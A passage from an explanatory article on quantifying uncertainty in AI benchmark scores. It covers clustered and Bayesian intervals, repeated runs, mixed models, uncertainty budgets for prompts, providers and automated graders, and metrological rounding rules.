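u² = u_simple² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and u grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

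Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has 9,622 questions, but its score is about as uncertain as if it had 1,000 independent ones. MGSM's questions fall into groups because it contains translations of the same problems. RACE-H, like DROP, has several questions per passage, but correcting for this barely changes its uncertainty. One therefore has to calculate the correction rather than guess its size from the benchmark's format.

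Survey researchers use a shortcut called the "design effect", which is also useful for planning an evaluation. If each group has m questions and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 198 questions came from 66 passages with three questions each, and ρ was 0.3, the variance would be 1.6 times as large and u would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 points.

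Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect sampling uncertainty on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants from each of ten templates. The simple 95% intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide, so the share that contained the score on the full pool fell from 99% to 51%.

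Clustered methods need many groups. Qiu also calculated intervals by resampling whole templates, and with ten templates their coverage was 85%. The same approach did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with 40 tasks from one repository, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ.

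Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates ρ was 0.74, which raises the simple standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured. With this correction, coverage on the grouped samples was between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%.

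Benchmark accuracy needs no such correction for shared passages. If the questions are fixed, the passages are too, so there is no chance of drawing easier or harder ones.

### Several runs per question

Many evaluators run each question several times and average the results. This reduces the within-question part of the variance, W/r, but does not change the between-question part, B.

Miller gives an example in which the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

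Repeated runs may narrow the interval less on real benchmarks than in Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems, five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run variation for averaging to remove. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, compared with 42% for the evenly spread chances in Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and repetition should help more at higher temperatures.

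To estimate W, one multiplies each question's share of right answers by its share of wrong ones, then by r/(r − 1), and averages the results over all questions. A question that the model gets right in four of five runs contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20, and one it always gets right contributes 0.

In the median LeetCode case, about 74% of the variance of a single answer was between problems. If the same were true of the model that scored 174 out of 198, its standard uncertainties in percentage points would be:

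| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | All answers pooled (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The last column shows a common mistake. Someone who runs 198 questions five times has 990 answers and may put n = 990 into the basic formula. This gives about half the correct uncertainty for generalized accuracy and about twice the correct uncertainty for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same factors in their data, where pooled intervals were 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

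They conclude that the main reason to repeat a run is to learn how large W is, since nobody can calculate an interval for benchmark accuracy without it. Two or three runs are enough for that. After that, money is usually better spent on new questions, unless they are expensive. On the LeetCode data, repetition began to pay once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. (Run-to-run variation matters more for the difference between two models, as Wang found.)

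Miller advises against removing W by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely answer. On true-or-false questions where the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would turn every chance into 0 or 1. B would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce the variance. It also changes the measurand, because the model may have a different accuracy at temperature zero than at the temperature people use. If the model answers with a single word or letter and no written reasoning, one can instead score the probability it assigns to the right answer, which removes W without changing the temperature.

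### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept Miller's case for error bars but object to calculating them with the CLT. Specialized benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions, because expert questions and long tasks are expensive to write, and the normal approximation is poor with so few questions.

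The formula sometimes gives obviously wrong intervals. If a model answers all 15 questions of a maths competition correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives 100% ± 0. If it answers 14 correctly, the interval extends to 106%. Even with 198 questions, the upper end passes 100% if the model makes one to three mistakes.

Less obviously, the intervals are also too narrow on average. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also contained the true accuracy too rarely. If a model answers all 15 of 15 questions correctly, for example, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

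One alternative is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The basic method calculates the standard error at the observed score p, while Wilson's calculates it at each possible true accuracy θ and keeps every θ for which the observed score would be unsurprising:

|p − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

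[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 out of 15, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to 15/(15 + 3.84), or 80%.

The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the accuracy before seeing any answers. Bowyer and colleagues treat all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S right and F wrong answers, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 15 right answers out of 15, the posterior is Beta(16, 1), and the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/16), or about 79%.

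| 95% interval, to the nearest percent | Basic formula (k = 1.96) | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100 to 100 | 80 to 100 | 79 to 100 |
| 14 of 15 | 81 to 106 | 70 to 99 | 70 to 98 |
| 174 of 198 | 83 to 92 | 83 to 92 | 83 to 92 |

For 174 out of 198, the choice of interval hardly matters. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are about 0.7 points lower than the basic one, a difference that disappears in the rounding here. The Bayesian method can also be used to calculate the probability that a model meets a threshold. If a buyer needs a generalized accuracy of at least 85%, the posterior probability that this model qualifies is about 86%.

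The simulations favored the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution they used as the prior. When the prior matches the true distribution, Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. In further tests where they did not match, coverage was generally still at least as good as with the basic formula. The Wilson interval also did well and needs no prior, so it is a good default for independent questions with one run each.

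Bowyer and colleagues agree that the basic formula is often good enough, but they decline to name a sample size above which it is safe. Such a threshold is unnecessary because the alternatives take only a few lines of code and do no worse on large benchmarks.

Sampling uncertainty is harder to calculate for small benchmarks with grouped questions. In the simulations, neither the basic formula nor Miller's clustered version produced intervals with the right coverage, and the Wilson interval ignores groups. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage, and the test data were again simulated from that same model.

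### Mixed models

An evaluator who runs many models repeatedly can learn more by modelling the individual answers. Keller and colleagues do this with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation.

The input is every model's result on every question and run, not the averages. The GLMM works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2 for 88%. Log-odds can take any value, so no prediction can fall below 0% or above 100%. In a simple version, the log-odds that model j correctly answers question i are

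a_j − d_i

where a_j is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. The abilities are fixed unknowns. The difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, and this combination of fixed and random terms is what makes the model "mixed". Software then finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit the observed answers.

The last step converts ability into generalized accuracy by averaging the model's chance of a correct answer over the distribution of question difficulties. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty, 27% on one 3 units harder, and 99% on one 3 units easier. If a third of the questions were at each difficulty, its accuracy would be 71%, compared with 88% if all were of average difficulty, so the result depends on how widely the difficulties vary.

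This approach needs more assumptions than an average does. It assumes that question difficulties are roughly normally distributed, and the simple version also assumes that a question hard for one model is equally hard for the others, apart from differences in overall ability. According to NIST, the GLMM's estimates are reliable when the GLMM is "well specified", and evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

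Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the basic formula gave much wider intervals than a method that used the repeated runs properly. For generalized accuracy, the basic formula's intervals were valid but the widest. Using the repeated runs narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

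Chemistry questions had especially high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were poor predictors of which questions the models would get wrong. The median estimated difficulty was nearly the same for questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert level. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

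On BIG-Bench Hard, the GLMM revealed a difference between two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question (a smaller W) but more between questions (a larger B). For the same number of questions and one run of each, the basic formula would give both tasks the same uncertainty. Extra runs would reduce it more for Formal Fallacies, while the penguin task would benefit more from new questions. NIST used the same breakdown to compare languages on Global-MMLU Lite.

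### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, has published a Bayesian framework and software package for nested data, such as questions within topics within subjects (*HiBayES*; Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025). In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions.

The analyst enters the number of right answers and attempts for each subject and specifies a model of how they arose. In this model, each subject has its own log-odds of success, drawn from a normal distribution that both subjects share, and the analyst chooses a prior for that distribution's centre and spread. Sharing the distribution pulls each subject's estimate somewhat towards the other's. This "partial pooling" strongly affects subjects with few questions and hardly affects those with thousands.

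The posterior usually has no simple formula, so the software draws thousands of random samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It runs four separate chains of samples, and the analyst checks that they agree and contain enough independent information. The reported interval is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the samples.

The hierarchical model gave 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. The ordinary 95% intervals are practically the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so with this much data the hierarchical model barely changes the uncertainty for each subject. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals and could make readers overconfident, but they are comparing a standard error, where k = 1, with a 95% interval, where k is about 2.

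The simple average over all 8,025 answers is about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of the overall score is instead midway between the two subjects' scores. The simple average gives every question equal weight, while the HiBayES estimate gives every subject equal weight. They measure different things, although Luettgau and colleagues treat the simple average as an overestimate. Anyone reporting an overall score therefore has to specify which one it is.

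Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for small datasets, even those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where the prior matters most. Their prior in this example treats differences between subjects of more than a few tenths in log-odds as unlikely, while the real gap between coding and reasoning was about 1.8. Thousands of answers easily overrode the prior, but with 20 questions per subject, it would have pulled the two scores most of the way together. They defend priors on the grounds that they are stated openly, so others can criticize them, and recommend simulating results from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible.

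The choice of distribution also matters. In another example, models made about ten attempts per setting at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. As with the LeetCode problems, they usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A standard binomial model predicts more results in between. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, fitted much better. They recommend it for evaluations of agents, where repeated attempts at the same task add much less information than attempts at new tasks would.

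## Adding the errors that sampling statistics leave out

A score of 174 right answers out of 198 has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 percentage points, which covers the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. A different prompt, a faulty answer key or a careless grader could also have changed the score, but the sampling formula doesn't include these effects. Metrologists handle them with an uncertainty budget, which lists all the sources of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and how they combine.

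JCGM lists ten common sources of uncertainty, including poorly known environmental conditions, inexact reference materials and approximations in the method. For a benchmark, the environment is the prompt and the software around the model, and the reference material is the answer key. A budget for a benchmark score needs at least these lines besides sampling:

| Source | How to find its size | Type of evaluation |
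|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and settings | Run several reasonable versions, several times each | A, or B if the limits come from tests of another model |
| Test software and model provider | Run the same model through different software and providers, and read the failed answers | A, or B if it relies on published differences |
| Automated grader | Have people mark a sample of the same answers | A, or B if it relies on the grader's record elsewhere |
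| Wrong answer keys | Have experts check a random sample of questions | A for the share of faulty questions, B for their effect on the score |
| Changes over time | Rerun an unchanging model at intervals | A, or B if it relies on experience with similar services |

### Prompts, software and providers

Evaluators ask the same GPQA-Diamond questions in different ways. Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries for running the benchmark and found four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Scores also varied by about this much when Epoch kept the implementation the same. The six-point range is therefore a rough guide to how much settings could matter, but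 it is not evidence that they do.

Settings matter more for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), agents often handled real technical faults such as timeouts well, yet could fail when someone worded the same request differently. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally,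 so evaluators can't assume that this entry in the uncertainty budget shrinks as models get better. The comment does not give the effect of rewording in percentage points, so evaluators still have to measure it on their own benchmarks.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond four times each through different providers, and every model's scores differed between providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some rejected requests because there were too many. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so three effort levels gave the same performance. Newer models fared worse than established ones.

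Most of these are faults, and JCGM's measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders. An evaluator who finds 12 empty answers should rerun those questions rather than score them as wrong and widen the interval by a few points. Epoch scored persistent errors as wrong in this test because it was studying the providers, but it normally clears them before publishing a score. Only the differences that remain after these repairs belong in the uncertainty budget.

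### A worked budget

Suppose the developer of the model that scored 174 out of 198 used one prompt and one temperature, and has no data on others. Epoch's range of 74% to 80% suggests that settings might move the score by up to 3 points in either direction. The developer can use a flat distribution between those limits, as the technician did for the voltmeter. The standard uncertainty is then 3/√3, or 1.7 points.

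| Source | Basis | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 174 of 198 right | A | 2.3 |
| Prompt and settings | Limits of ± 3 points, flat distribution | B | 1.7 |
| Combined (u_c) | √(2.3² + 1.7²) | | 2.9 |
| Expanded (U, k = 2) | 2 × 2.9 | | 5.8 |

The interval now runs from about 82% to 94%. The settings component is about three-quarters as large as the sampling component, but it widens the interval by only a quarter because the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the components' squares.

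This budget sets the other lines to zero. That may be reasonable for a multiple-choice test that the developer runs on its own servers within a few days and scores with a script that only has to read a letter. The budget also assumes that the answer key is right.

The flat distribution is a guess, but other guesses give similar results. A triangular distribution is more realistic if values near the middle are more likely than values near the limits. The standard uncertainty is then 3/√6, or 1.2 points, and U falls from 5.8 to 5.2. JCGM advises collecting more data whenever a component based on such limits makes up a significant part of the total, as it does here.

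A more serious problem with the 1.7 points is that they include randomness in the model that the 2.3 points already cover. Epoch used the same 198 questions for every setting, so the choice of questions did not contribute to the spread between settings, but the model's randomness did. JCGM warns against this double counting and allows a Type B component only to the extent that the effect is not already visible in the scatter of the observations. If randomness caused the whole six-point range, the settings line should be zero and U should go back to 4.6.

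To separate the two, one can run each setting several times and subtract the noise:

s²(settings) = s²(averages) − s²(runs) / r

Here s(averages) is the standard deviation of the average scores for the different settings, s(runs) is the standard deviation between runs with the same setting, and r is the number of runs per setting. Suppose an evaluator runs each of five prompts four times. The five averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and runs with the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The result is 1.5² − 2.0²/4 = 1.25, so the standard uncertainty from the prompt is 1.1 points and U is 5.1. If the result is negative, the effect was too small to detect.

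The settings line is now a Type A evaluation, though a crude one, because by JCGM's formula a standard deviation from five values is uncertain by about 35%. Evaluators who have run five prompts can also publish the average of the five scores, which reduces this component to 1.1/√5, or 0.5 points.

### Changes over time

A score can also go out of date. Epoch notes that new models often come with bugs that providers fix later, but it did not measure how much those fixes change scores. A model's host can update it without changing its name.

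JCGM recommends check standards and control charts for this kind of problem. A check standard is a stable object that a laboratory measures repeatedly, and a control chart plots the results to show whether they stay within their usual range. An evaluator could use an open-weight model stored on its own computers as a check standard and rerun the benchmark on it every month. If that model's score changes, something in the test software has changed. If its score stays the same while a hosted model's score changes, the cause is probably on the provider's side.

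Any scatter in the monthly scores beyond the normal variation between runs gives a Type A estimate for this line. If a single run has a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy, as in the earlier example, a one-point shift will look like noise. An evaluator who has run the benchmark only once can instead give the date of the test and claim nothing about later versions.

### Correcting faulty questions

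Suppose experts find three mistakes in the answer key for the 198 questions, and the model answered all three of those questions correctly. When the size and direction of an error are known, JCGM advises correcting the result rather than enlarging the uncertainty, except in very special circumstances. The developer should therefore report the corrected score of 177 out of 198, or 89.4%, instead of keeping the published 87.9% and adding 1.5 points to the uncertainty.

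A wider interval would be misleading because it extends equally in both directions, even though the developer knows that the error lowered the score. After the correction, the uncertainty budget needs a line only for what is still unknown, such as mistakes the experts missed.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) presents a way to find faulty questions without checking all of them. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. The method calculates how strongly each question correlates with the rest across dozens of models and flags those with the lowest correlations. Experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the most faulty questions among those reviewed, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

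That figure covers only the questions the method ranked as most suspicious, so it is not the error rate of a benchmark. A budget needs the share of faulty questions in a random sample. The method can also flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the others.

Truong and colleagues say that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are invalid, although the labels they use to test their method mark 88 of 997 questions, or nearly 9%, as invalid. Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

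The grading script can introduce more errors than the answer key. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored on HELM, a public leaderboard, and found that about 30 were invalid. Roughly 28 of those had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. On a question about popsicle and ice cream prices, the script accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalized models that wrote prices in the same format as the question.

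Faulty questions lower some models' scores more than others. A wrong answer key penalizes only models that find the right answer, and an overly strict grading script penalizes only models that write their answers in a certain style. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before an earlier team removed or corrected faulty questions, and second from the top afterwards. The jump was probably this large because the best models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so a few questions are enough to reorder them. Because the effect differs so much between models, evaluators have to rescore each one and can't apply a standard correction to all of them.

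### Errors in automated graders

A script can't grade an essay or a long explanation, so evaluators often use another language model to do it. Some of its grades will be wrong, and these errors can bias the overall score as well as add noise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by two rates. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the expected score from the grader is

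p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

In one of their examples, the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets an expected score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 88% gets 83%. The grader's errors raise the expected scores of models whose true accuracy is below 75% and lower the scores of those above it. They also shrink the gap between these two models from 38 points to 23.

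This is a known bias, so the rule about correcting applies. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

To estimate the two rates, people mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The sample is finite, so the correction has an uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues combine it with the sampling uncertainty:

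u = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-marked sample. (Their published interval also includes small adjustments for small samples.)

Suppose this grader marks 164 of 198 answers (83%) as correct, and people have checked it on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The corrected score is 88%, with a standard uncertainty of 6.3 points, nearly three times the 2.3 points for a test with perfect marking. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.6 for this grader.

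Most of a strong model's answers are right, so checking the grader on right answers is more useful than checking it on wrong ones. Four times as many checks on right answers would reduce the 6.3 points to 5.1, while four times as many on wrong answers would barely change the figure. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

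When a grader compares two answers and picks the better one, it may favour whichever comes first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a grader prefers answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and their average, 0.90, corresponds to a preference of 71% without the effect of order. If A had only been shown first, nobody could tell how much of the 80% was due to its position. Zhang and colleagues found systematic order effects in real data when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of texts.

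Grading errors can distort other measurements more than they distort accuracy. The Princeton researchers found mistakes in the grading of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the grader marks the solution wrong. On a subset of tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

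### Errors that all the answers share

Adding questions reduces the sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the grader. With the grader above and 200 human-marked answers, the standard uncertainty of the corrected score would still be 4.5 points if the benchmark had a million questions. The same correction applies to every answer, so an error in the estimated rates shifts the whole score.

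The same thing happened with JCGM's ten resistors, whose total was uncertain by 1 ohm and not 0.32 because they shared one standard. The general formula for combining uncertainties has an extra term for each pair of inputs:

u_c² = Σ (c_i u_i)² + 2 Σ c_i c_j u_i u_j r_ij

where r_ij is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, and the second sum covers each pair once. If every correlation is 1 and every c is positive, the uncertainties simply add up, which gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm.

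Suppose a developer publishes an average over ten benchmarks, all scored by the same grader. Each score has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points from sampling and 2 points from the grader. The sampling errors are independent, so their contribution to the uncertainty of the average falls to 2.3/√10, or 0.7 points. If the developer treats the grader's errors as independent too, their contribution falls to 0.6 points and the expanded uncertainty U (k = 2) is 1.9 points. If the grader is too strict or too lenient by the same amount on every benchmark, its contribution stays at 2 points and U is 4.3 points.

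JCGM recommends treating the shared influence as a separate input. The developer would average the ten scores and then add one line for the grader. The real correlation is probably between 0 and 1, because a grader can be strict about essays and lenient about code. Human marks on a sample from each benchmark would show how much the grader's errors vary across benchmarks.

In principle, an error that affects two models' scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The second score has a c of −1, which makes the extra term negative and reduces the uncertainty of the difference. This works only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models' answers.

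Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Fiedler measured each grader's quality with Youden's J, the denominator in the correction (q₀ + q₁ − 1). J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

| Subject | Grader | J on answers by Gemma 3 12B | J on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
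|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models' answers could be due to chance in maths, but were too large for that in biology. Using one correction for both models could then put the less accurate model ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie. A J of 0.09 is also nearly useless for a correction, because dividing by it multiplies any error by about eleven.

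Fiedler's simulations gave more reliable results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human marks:

θ = (human score on the sample) + λ × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance. With a poor grader it is close to zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human marks. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays unbiased even when the share of right answers differs between the human-marked sample and the test. But that holds only if the grader's error rates depend solely on whether an answer is right, and Fiedler's biology results show that they can also depend on which model wrote it. It is safest to have people mark a random sample of each model's own answers to the test, which avoids both problems but costs more.

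### Is there a well-defined quantity to measure?

One can object that reporting an uncertainty of 5.8 points is also false precision, because it implies that "how good a model is at science" has a single value, as the length of a steel bar does, when it doesn't. JCGM's guide is mainly for quantities that have a single value.

If the definition of the measurand is incomplete, a range of values fits it. This range adds a component called definitional uncertainty, which belongs in the budget if it is large enough to matter. The settings line in the worked budget is an example. "The model's score on GPQA-Diamond" does not specify a prompt or a temperature, so several slightly different scores fit the description. A developer who specifies both can delete the line, but then the result applies only to that prompt and temperature.

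Sometimes the range is too wide for a single number to be useful. When a quantity depends on some condition, JCGM's approach is to measure that dependence. If the scaffold can change an agent's score by 11 or 15 points, a separate score for each scaffold is more informative than an average with a very wide interval.

The vocabulary of metrology says that definitional uncertainty should be negligible compared with the other components, which is a problem for AI. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, faced a version of this with models that estimate a physical quantity from sensor data. The relationship between the inputs and the result comes from training, not from a known law, so it adds an uncertainty that more data can't always make negligible. They include it as another component:

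u = √( u²(physical inputs) + u²(model) )

They also give a simulation method for cases where the distributions are far from normal. Their examples, the output of a power plant and the charge of a battery, both have reference values to compare the model with. Nobody has a reference value for a language model's knowledge of science, so this comparison isn't possible for a benchmark.

Another version of the objection is that a benchmark starts from labels, not quantities. "Correct" and "incorrect" are categories, as are the answers A, B, C and D, and categories with no order have no standard deviation. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GUM does not cover uncertainty for such labels, and proposes an extension. It replaces the single label with a probability for each possible label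 and, if needed, summarizes the spread of the probabilities on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all labels equally likely).

The uncertainty reported for a classifier's output depends on how its probabilities are summarized. Suppose one classifier gives four labels probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 50%, 17%, 17% and 16%. A measure based only on the top probability gives both an uncertainty of 0.67. Entropy, which uses all four probabilities, gives 0.57 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the first classifier puts nearly all its probability on two labels.

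Bilson and colleagues also show how to use these probabilities in later calculations, which makes the idea useful for benchmarks. Suppose a grader is certain about 178 of the 198 answers and gives each of the other 20 a 50% chance of being right. Those 20 add 10 right answers to the expected total. If the doubts are unrelated, the standard uncertainty is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2 answers (1.1 percentage points). If they all depend on the same unclear rule in the marking scheme, the 20 answers are right or wrong together, and the standard uncertainty is 10 answers (5.1 percentage points).

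This handles the step from labels to a score, but Bilson and colleagues' examples are land-cover maps and heart rhythms, not benchmarks. Metrologists have not agreed on a standard method, and the committee in charge of the vocabulary is still discussing a chapter on such properties.

The objection therefore doesn't hold for a narrow claim about a model's expected score on questions like these under stated conditions, because that score is defined well enough to have an uncertainty. Some lines of the uncertainty budget will be rough judgements, but leaving a line out is also a judgement, since it sets that component to zero. Rough lines make U approximate, which limits how many of its digits are justified.

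The objection still holds for broader claims. An interval of 82% to 94% is not an estimate of how well the model would do in a laboratory, because that is a different quantity, and nobody has measured how closely the test score tracks it. Adding a few points for "real-world relevance" would be a guess, and it would make the budget falsely precise in the way the critics say.

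## Choosing how many digits to report

How many digits to report for a score depends on its uncertainty, so it is the last thing to decide. JCGM (clause 7.2.6) advises giving the uncertainty to at most two significant digits, counting from the first nonzero digit, and rounding the result to match. For example, a resistance of 10.05762 Ω with a standard uncertainty of 27 mΩ (0.027 Ω) is rounded to 10.058 Ω, so that both figures end at the third decimal place.

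Accredited calibration laboratories must report the expanded uncertainty on their certificates to at most two significant digits. This requirement comes from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC, 2020), whose members accredit laboratories around the world.

### The steps

NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values*, known as GLP 9, turns the rule into a procedure:

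1. Calculate the expanded uncertainty without rounding anything along the way.
2. Round it to its first two significant digits.
3. Round the result to the same decimal place, in the same unit.

GLP 9 allows three ways of doing the second step and asks laboratories to document which they use. In one of its examples, the calibration of a weight gives a correction of 4.3415 mg with an expanded uncertainty of 2.0478 mg:

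| Option | How it rounds the uncertainty | Reported correction |
|---|---|---|
| A (even/odd) | To the nearest digit, with exact ties going to the even digit | 4.3 mg ± 2.0 mg |
| B (spreadsheet) | To the nearest digit, with exact ties normally going up | 4.3 mg ± 2.0 mg |
| C (round up) | Up, if anything follows the second digit | 4.3 mg ± 2.1 mg |

Option A is meant to avoid the slight upward bias that always rounding ties up gives a long column of data. Option C is the cautious choice, for example when someone has to check an uncertainty against a limit. JCGM also allows rounding up, as from 10.47 mΩ to 11 mΩ, but it appeals to common sense and rounds 28.05 kHz down to 28 kHz, where Option C would give 29 kHz. The choice hardly matters for AI scores.

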